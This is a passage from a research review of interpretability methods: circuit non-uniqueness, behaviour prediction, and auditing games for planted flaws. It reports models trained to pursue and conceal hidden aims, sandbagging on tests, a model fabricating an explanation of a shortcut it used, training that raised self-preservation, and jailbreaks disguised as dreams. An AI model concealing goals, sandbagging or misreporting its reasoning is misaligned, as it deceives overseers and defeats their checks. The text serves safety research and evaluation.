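Let circuit 1 be route 1 plus the final gate, and circuit 2 be route 2 plus the final gate, with zeros in place of anything removed. Each circuit gives the right answer on all four inputs. Removing either one eliminates the behaviour, because both include the final gate. Neither contains an unnecessary edge. Both circuits therefore meet all three criteria, yet they describe different calculations.

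*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. Here each circuit has eight edges and they share only the edge from the final gate to the output, so the overlap is 1/15, or about 7%.

An intervention on the whole network would show that neither explanation is complete. If the network used only route 1, then with inputs 0 and 1, setting "A or B" to 0 would change the output to 0. The output stays at 1 because route 2 still works. Researchers who know about both routes can describe the network correctly, but the three criteria do not require them to look for a second route.

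### How many explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for rival explanations in networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

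They also started with two algorithms for exclusive or and searched the network for places where each might be running. Both algorithms could be mapped onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 different ways in total. So the problem also affects tests that do more than compare outputs. Correctly predicting the result of every interchange intervention still left several algorithms, and several locations for each, as possible explanations.

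As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the interpretations to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different interpretation.

These networks are tiny and perform very simple tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model would allow. One result suggests that the problem could be milder in a model trained on more tasks. When the researchers trained a network of fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four. A language model has to fit a vast number of skills into its parameters, which may reduce the number of possible explanations. But it also has far more parts that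 could be combined into a circuit. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should have to show why.

### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction needs a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm that solves the task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

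Their theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can. Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart. Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and it solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently powerful map can compute the algorithm's variables from them. If each output has some layer state that produces it, the map can also convert a changed variable into activations that give the desired output. The map then does the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve the input and produce an output from the state it receives.

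Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on identifying the indirect object. The algorithm they proposed as an explanation first determines the order of the two names and then picks one. With flexible non-linear maps, it reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random parameters, which could not do the task.

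Two further results suggest how to guard against this. The non-linear map did badly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so it had not found a general rule. With only linear maps, accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, as it should in a good test. Most work on causal abstraction already uses linear maps.

A test restricted to linear maps could miss concepts that models represent nonlinearly, and researchers have found such concepts. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They lean towards linear maps because of their experimental results but say they cannot justify this formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that these maps, too, may have solved part of the task themselves.

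### Finding the same steps another way

Agreement between different methods is more valuable if several explanations can pass the same test. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits in a model's own neurons instead of using a transcoder. This avoids the transcoder's error terms and the risk that its mechanism might differ from the model's.

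They began with a simple task in Llama 3.1 8B, making a verb agree with its subject. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb form remained with only the circuit running, and how much remained with the circuit ablated, using the same kind of scale as loss recovered. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Their circuits came close to both scores with about 200 neurons. When they also specified the connections, they needed around 100,000 edges to keep just over 80% of the performance.

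The team then repeated the Dallas case study in the version of Llama trained for conversation. Their method selected 257 influential neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like those Anthropic had found, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

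This is good evidence that the intermediate step through Texas was not an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder, but weaker evidence for the details of either diagram. The researchers knew what Anthropic had found when they chose and grouped the 23 neurons, and they left out more than nine-tenths of the neurons their method had selected. They also studied a different model, so they did not test the explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A harder test would apply both methods to one model and have people label the neurons without knowing the transcoder's result.

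Arora and colleagues compared the two accounts by eye. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to measure whether two models work alike without first explaining either. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each model by altering parts that its circuit does not use, then test whether a variant's activations resemble those of its own parent more than those of the other model. The score is near 1 if neither parent is consistently closer, and near 0 if each variant is clearly closer to its own parent.

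They calibrated the score on the task of checking whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Models scored high when compared with others that used the same algorithm. Comparisons between different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and comparisons between sorting and counting averaged 0.01. The score could therefore distinguish models whose answers were almost identical.

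Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on identifying the indirect object. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This matches earlier studies, which found that each family uses a consistent circuit of its own. If the method held up for larger models, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. But the method relies on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so any mistake in finding the circuit affects the comparison. Two pairs of models from different families also looked more alike than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

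### One mechanism or several good descriptions

Sceptics conclude from the work on non-uniqueness that passing an intervention test cannot show that an explanation is the model's own mechanism. If 45,543 accounts of a six-neuron network pass, a researcher who presents one of them has shown only that it is one of those that pass. For a language model, nobody can list the other passing accounts. The researcher will usually stop at the first account that makes sense, so the choice depends largely on what that person finds plausible.

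Proponents can reply that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts behaviour and allows people to control it, even if it isn't unique. Méloux and colleagues set out this position themselves. They compare it to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Engineers can build a bridge without deciding which formulation is true.

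The comparison works only if the rival explanations predict the same result for every intervention that matters, and the two exclusive-or circuits do not. A developer who thought route 1 was the whole mechanism and deleted it would find the behaviour unchanged. If the behaviour were harmful, the mistake could be serious. Descriptions that differ only in how they group or name the same steps are less worrying, because they would lead the developer to make the same change.

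Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use an example from neuroscience to show that an intervention can mislead even when its effect is large. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits that depended on the region. They argue that showing a part matters to a behaviour does not show what the part does. To find out, researchers should state the operation they think the part performs and predict which later activations will change, how they will change, and which will stay the same. This would rule out many explanations that predict only the final answer.

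Hu and colleagues also give proponents some support. Retraining a sparse autoencoder changes many of its features, but they cite evidence that the larger subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. Similarly, a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training even as different components take over parts of it. Two explanations that differ on particular features may therefore describe the same larger organisation, and that may be the right level for judging whether an explanation is correct.

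How much uniqueness matters depends on the claim. Anthropic's swap of Texas for California is enough to support the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the state as a step before answering "Austin". To claim that the model reaches that answer only this way, researchers would have to rule out every other route, including the shortcut already in Anthropic's graph.

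## Predicting behaviour that has not been observed

When several explanations fit everything a model has done so far, researchers can ask what each one implies about a case nobody has tried. In October 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, proposed a demanding version of this test. It would require people to know enough about an AI's thinking to predict it, even where it differs from human thought.

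The last condition matters because people can often guess a model's answer by asking what a sensible person would say. Anyone who knows American geography can predict "Austin" without learning anything about Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which few people would expect from reading the question. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) cites earlier research that traced such errors to neurons related to dates. Suppressing those neurons corrected the answer. Someone who knew about them might have predicted the mistake, because 9/11 comes after 9/9 in a calendar.

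In an earlier challenge, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone would find, by the end of 2026, a kind of representation inside a language model that AI and cognitive science did not already know in 2006. Map coordinates for the Eiffel Tower would not qualify, because video games stored places that way long before then.

Researchers have tried to predict what a model will do on new prompts, how often it will produce a very rare output, and how further training will change it. Running the model on a single harmless prompt is easier than predicting its output, but prediction becomes valuable when there are too many prompts to run, when running them is dangerous, or when the model does not exist yet. In those cases, predictions based on an explanation of the model's internals have to be more accurate than forecasts made without looking inside the model.

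### New prompts

Huang's team at Transluce, an AI research group, trained a system to predict behaviour from activations. They built their predictive concept decoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder takes Llama's activations at a middle layer and keeps, for each token, the 16 most active of 32,768 candidate concepts.
2. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with some extra trained parameters, receives those concepts and a question about Llama, such as whether it is using a shortcut.
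3. The decoder writes an answer, which the researchers compare with what Llama does.

The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pass on concepts that help answer many different questions. The team trained the encoder and decoder together to predict the next words of web pages, then trained the decoder further on questions about what Llama assumes about its user.

To test the system on jailbreaks, the researchers took 50 requests that Llama normally refuses and disguised each in three ways, for example as part of a dream. They kept the disguised requests that produced a harmful answer, gave the decoder only the activations from the prompt, and asked it what Llama was thinking about. On the dream prompts, the decoder identified the harmful action half the time. Every other method, including asking Llama itself, succeeded less than 30% of the time.

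Llama is a weak baseline, because a stronger language model might have recognised the request just by reading the prompt. The experiment also used only prompts that had already led to a harmful answer, so it does not show how often the decoder would raise a false alarm, or whether it can tell a jailbreak that will work from one that will fail.

In another experiment, the team asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,973rd, and put the answer in the prompt as a secret shortcut. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the shortcut more often than Llama did. But it did best when the researchers removed the 16-concept limit and passed the activations straight through, which left no short list of concepts for a person to check.

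Where the list exists, it can be weaker evidence than it seems. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request. Asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent evidence, but the same label also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for reasons unrelated to the law.

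A more direct test would ask some forecasters to predict a model's output from the prompt alone, and others to predict it from the prompt and an explanation:

gain = accuracy with prompt and explanation − accuracy with prompt alone

The forecasters could be people or language models. An explanation that only restated the prompt would score zero, however accurate the forecasts were. The critic of Goodfire's neuron labels wanted this kind of gain when asking for explanations that were better than reading the prompt.

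### Rare outputs

A model that does something harmful on one prompt in a billion will probably pass a test of a million prompts, then fail in a service that handles many billions. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center looked for ways to estimate such small probabilities.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a small transformer's top prediction on random strings of tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be likely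 to produce the token even once.

Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the token, then correct for the search by giving less weight to inputs that would seldom occur by chance. Another method works from activations and does not need to find an example:

1. Record the activations just before the output on n random inputs.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts, a and b, that are uncorrelated across the sample.
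3. Assume that the parts are also independent, and combine every a with every b. This turns n real sets of activations into n² artificial ones.
4. Count the share of the artificial sets that would produce the token.

With 65,536 real sets, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to register an event with a probability of one in a billion.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p:

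error = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the formula penalises falsely reassuring underestimates more heavily. The table gives average errors. The constant guess is the single number that works best when used for every token, and it represents what ordinary sampling can achieve.

| Model | Constant guess | Activation method | Better search method |
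|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.48 |

The activation method did better than the constant guess but worse than the search methods, and its advantage over the guess shrank as the models grew. More samples improved it only up to a point, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the assumption of independence. The search methods use gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the target's score, so they are not a pure black-box baseline.

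Wu and Hilton still favour work on activations because a search for inputs can fail completely. If a model output a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen hash, but anyone could estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A search could fail in the same way on a model that misbehaved only after a secret password.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu studied the same models and inputs. They objected that the original evaluation had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without the adjustment, the search methods often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens.

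Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations. It treats a rare event as a chain of more likely ones, just as five successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, have a combined probability of one in 100,000. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the earlier activation method on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more, the earlier activation method did best, because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety auditor might prefer.

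These methods estimate how much of the distribution of final activations falls in the region that produces the token, but they don't explain how the earlier layers produce those activations. They also predict only single tokens in tiny models, whereas the failures that worry people usually involve long texts or sequences of actions. For such behaviour, Parulekar and Liu point to a 2025 method by Jones and colleagues that needs only the model's outputs. It measures how readily each prompt in a small test set produces the behaviour, then uses extreme value statistics to forecast the risk at the scale of a public service.

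### What further training will do

Developers often train a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, which can change its behaviour in other contexts. Models trained to write insecure code, for instance, have recommended dangerous actions in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to predict changes in a model's personality from its activations. Researchers prompt a model to display a trait, such as malice, then prompt it to suppress the trait. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that represents the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these directions predict and control the personality shifts that narrow training produces. Researchers can induce misalignment by adding more of the direction to the activations and suppress it by subtracting the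 direction.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used seven directions of this kind, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they measured how far a model's activations had moved along each direction, and used these measurements to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers. They fitted the predictor on four training datasets and tested it on three others, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 1.8% of the 217 checkpoints at which the model had become dangerous, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the 251 safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, it flagged the model no later than the point at which the rate of misaligned answers crossed the danger threshold.

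Those low error rates came from an easier task than forecasting from the data alone, because training had already begun to change the model by the time the predictions were made. The new datasets also resembled the old ones. The predictor had learned from harmful medical advice, and its tests included harmful financial, legal and medical advice. Nghiem and colleagues warn that a different training method or a longer run may require fitting the predictor again.

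Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict how a model would behave after training on a set of examples, before doing any of that training. They averaged the activations that the examples produced in the model, added this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and took its answers as the prediction. The examples relied on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. People and language models had screened out any visible reference to the preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

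| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two black-box methods, searching the data for keywords and asking GPT-4o to judge the data, predicted 0% in every case, so the activations did contain information that these methods missed. But the activation-based method gave little indication of how strong the preference for Reagan would become, and it got the direction wrong for New York. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result as the prediction, which they could do only because they already knew the outcome.

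Even training on ordinary data with no hidden preference cut New York's share to 0.8%, so most of the fall probably had nothing to do with the special dataset. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences for animals also rose and fell when the training data favoured none of them. The more often a model named an animal at the start, the more that preference tended to fluctuate, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. Anyone can measure this starting frequency from the model's outputs, but it does not predict which way the preference will move.

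Black-box forecasts can also do well on broader changes in a model's character. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (October 2026), Hunter, Terry and colleagues trained three models to display each of 24 traits, using 50 examples per trait, and measured how the other 23 changed. They then compared ways of forecasting these side effects. None of the forecasts in the table uses activations.

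| Forecast based on | Rank correlation with the real side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to display the trait | 0.58 |
| The average change from training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

The predictor in the third row scores well even though it ignores which trait the researchers were training. It assumes only that the model will drift as it usually does. For Qwen3.5-9B, that drift was largely back towards the model as it was before assistant training. A method based on internals would have to beat this figure to show that it provides any information about a particular trait.

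Human intuition predicted some of the side effects poorly. Training the models to be cooperative made them care less about the user and comply more often with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. Training them to claim sentience strengthened their inclination to preserve themselves. Yudkowsky's standard covers departures from human thought like these, and the best available way to predict them was to train another model and observe the results.

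Researchers have had more success using internals to forecast the side effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) studied 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. It used activations from the unsteered model to predict whether strengthening one behaviour would raise or lower another, and its predictions were substantially more accurate than simple baselines. This is probably easier than predicting the effects of training, which can change every layer at once.

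### Surprise accounting

A predictor can be accurate because it has stored the answers. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a criterion that charges an explanation for its length as well as its errors:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once it is given

Both quantities are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly predicting one fair coin toss removes 1 bit of surprise. The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of yes-or-no facts it has to state without giving a reason. The total of the two quantities is lower with a good explanation than with no explanation.

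The centre's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Both halves of the circuit receive all eight, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of input values.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
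| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, 256 outputs of TRUE are as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

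Stating the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits. The pattern implies that the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. That saves 15.08 bits, barely more than the pattern takes to state. The last pattern takes 7 bits and shows that one half always computes the opposite of the other, so one of them must be true and no surprise remains.

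A table listing all 256 outputs would also leave no surprise, but it would take 256 bits to write down, so it would be no better than having no explanation. But if a network has memorised unrelated facts and no shorter account exists, a list of those facts is the best available explanation under this criterion.

The same arithmetic applies when someone has tried only some of the inputs. After 20 results of TRUE, there are only 20 bits of surprise to explain, so a 23-bit explanation would increase the total. After 54 results, the full explanation has a lower total than the one that mentions only the OR gate, and it correctly predicts the outputs for the 202 untried inputs.

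An explanation can lower the total without being a proof. The fact about the OR gate does so, though it proves nothing about any particular input. The Alignment Research Center thinks that proofs are unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of every interaction between parts. It proposes instead to assume that parts are unrelated, and to revise the estimate when someone points out a relationship. The conclusion is only as reliable as the search for relationships, which is a weakness if a model contains a hidden trigger.

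The number of bits also depends on prior assumptions about the circuit. Specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only possibilities and equally likely. That assumption is somewhat arbitrary, and for a language model the possibilities are far less clear. This is one obstacle to formalizing the criterion.

The centre has since looked for a definition tied more closely to estimation. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that researchers should be able to estimate any quantity from a network's structure at least as well as they can by running the network on random inputs. A method that did so would count as a mechanistic understanding of that quantity. Parulekar and Liu cite a 2026 result in which such calculations outperformed sampling for some networks, including on rare events. Those networks had random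 parameters, so they contained no learned mechanism. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director describes finding explanations of trained networks, and using them to detect misalignment, as "an ambitious bet".

### Predicting without explaining

Predictions appeal to both sides of the debate because they are hard to fake. Researchers can state a prediction before they see the result, and draw the test cases at random so that nobody can pick favourable ones.

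Accurate forecasts don't show that anyone has found a mechanism. The best forecast in the experiment by Hunter and colleagues came from training other models and assuming that the next one would behave similarly. Even an exact copy of a model would predict all its behaviour without explaining any of it. The copy would get a perfect score on a test of prediction alone, but it would fail as an explanation under surprise accounting because it is as long as the model.

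Conversely, people can understand a mechanism and still be unable to predict what it will do. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well, but small errors in their measurements grow until a forecast for a particular day is useless. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that an advanced AI acting in the world may be similarly hard to predict. Its behaviour may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can predict it faster than running the system itself. If so, an explanation of its circuits could be completely correct and still fail Yudkowsky's test.

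That argument is strongest against predicting exact behaviour. A meteorologist who cannot say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July can still say that July will be warmer than January. The essay itself acknowledges that coarser models of a system have a realistic chance of making robust predictions. Likewise, a safety team does not need to know every word a model will write if it can show that the model will not sabotage the team's work. But a coarse prediction usually describes what happens in most cases, and the team needs to rule out sabotage in the exceptions too.

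Nanda sets a lower standard. As Wiblin summarises his view, identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should be enough to help people "muddle through" if other safety methods fill the gaps. This could be a sensible aim for monitoring a model whose concepts are mostly familiar. It would fall short of Yudkowsky's standard if the missing 10% were the concepts with no human counterpart, which people would find hardest to recognise and label.

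## Finding flaws planted on purpose

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they have a known answer to check an investigation against, which they lack for a released model. One team trains a bad behaviour into a model and usually trains the model to deny it. Investigators who do not know what the behaviour is then examine the model and submit a diagnosis, which the first team compares with what it planted.

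The organisers also decide what the investigators may use. If people who can look inside the model find the flaw more often than people who can only talk to it, the difference shows how much looking inside helps.

Early tests of this kind used image classifiers. Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues planted trojans, hidden rules that make a classifier give the wrong label when an image contains a certain trigger. They then showed people pictures generated by interpretability tools and asked them to identify the trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reports that no tool helped people succeed more than half the time, and that none worked when the trigger was a visual style. Entrants to a later competition set a new record on the same benchmark, but *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) concluded that helping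 people diagnose trojans reliably was still hard.

### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known test on a language model is the auditing game that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, recount how the team planted it:

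1. They trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences when answering users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

Leaving out five preferences let the team check whether the model had learned 47 separate habits or a goal of pleasing reward models. Only a model with that goal would also act on the five omitted preferences.

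Four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing its planted aim. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams with access to the model's weights (its parameters) and samples of its training data all uncovered the aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

This result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the winning teams had the training data as well as the weights. Some investigators used a sparse autoencoder and found features that were active when the model was pursuing its hidden aim, but the autoencoder had been trained on the planted documents. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI investigators, which could succeed with an autoencoder trained on those documents but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues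 suggest that the autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating passages.

Researchers could also sometimes get the model to reveal its planted aim in conversation. Marks told VentureBeat that this happened when they made it write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method worked on the original model in only 1.2% of samples, and that asking it to continue a third-person description of the assistant worked in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the replication, which planted the same aim in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

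The researchers got better results from an ordinary sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents. One of its features was active when the model acted on many of its odd preferences and when it processed text about the fictitious study. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and they don't know whether an investigator without that knowledge would have recognized its significance.

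A game at the UK AI Security Institute went much worse for the investigators. The flaw was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. One team made five models, two sandbagging and three harmless, and another team had to say which were which. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the investigators classified one model correctly using black-box techniques and "deception probes", simple classifiers that read activations for signs of dishonesty. When the organisers also let them train the models further, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. The institute, which modelled the game's design on Anthropic's work, says it studied ten detection methods in all.

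### AI investigators

A human team can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers can restart an AI investigator from scratch as often as they like, so they can measure how often it wins and which tools help.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an AI agent that won the original game in 13% of attempts. It could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data, and the last two were essential. The agent tended to stick to an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

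Pooling helps because different runs make different mistakes. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But someone reading the ten reports would still have to recognise the right one. The researchers also developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so its score may overstate its ability.

In the same project, a different agent held hundreds of probing conversations with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also needed a person to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced and sort good leads from bad.

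### Describing activations in words

The human teams and AI agents that uncovered the reward-model aim all had access to the model's training data. A real model's training data may not reveal a flaw, because the relevant examples could be extremely rare or the flaw might not come from any particular examples. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, are an attempt to find a hidden aim without the training data.

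A natural language autoencoder does the same job as a sparse autoencoder, but it compresses each activation into a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of active features:

1. Researchers run the model on some text and record an activation, h, at one layer.
2. The first module, a modified copy of the model, receives h as though it were a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The second module, a copy of the model's earlier layers, receives only the description and tries to rebuild h.
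4. Training rewards the first module for descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding, and adjusts the second to rebuild more accurately.

The score is

share of variation explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt h) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

A pair of modules that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The pairs Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

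This score doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two modules could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained the modules on summaries written by another Claude model. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The second module could still rebuild the activations almost as well.

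A bigger problem is that the descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the text, and further training did not reduce the rate. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a particular source that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. Researchers can catch errors about the text by reading it, but they have no such way to check claims about what the model is thinking.

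To see whether the descriptions are useful anyway, the team returned to the auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. Sonnet won if its report showed that the audited model knew its own odd habits exploited known biases in reward models. In a typical win, Sonnet got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the activations behind the answer, and found one that described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases.

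Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators without access to the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time when they used natural language autoencoders. Without these autoencoders, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Natural language autoencoders also raised the success rate when investigators could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders made no reliable difference with or without the training data.

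When investigators could search only the earliest training data, which included the planted documents, the descriptions gave no benefit. Searching was enough, because a query such as "reward model" turned up the fictitious study almost at once. Investigators did better with this part of the data than with all of it, because when they had data from the later stages of training, they expected to find the cause there and mostly searched that.

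The jump from under 3% to at least 12% is the clearest case so far of a tool that reads activations finding a planted aim when other methods could not. But more than four in five attempts still failed, even though the set-up favoured success. The team read activations just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same flawed model had located a feature for reward-model bias. Someone looking for an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose, and autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but never the aim behind them.

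The researchers also changed the marking scheme to credit reports that used the model's activations, rather than its training data, to show its awareness. The change was reasonable because the old scheme undervalued that evidence, but it makes the results not comparable with the 13% from 2025. The investigating model and its software were also different.

### Fifty-six flawed models

Testing tools on one flawed model cannot establish which ones work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained four models in different ways to have each one. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. Within each half, some models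 received stronger training against confessing than others.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers added one tool at a time. Black-box tools use only inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change activations. For the three most successful tools, a helper model rather than the investigator wrote a varied set of prompts.

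| Tool added to chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target continues plain text, with helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, with helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Investigator writes the start of the target's reply, with helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | White-box | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the three black-box tools did no better than chat. The honesty direction did harm because it made models admit to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

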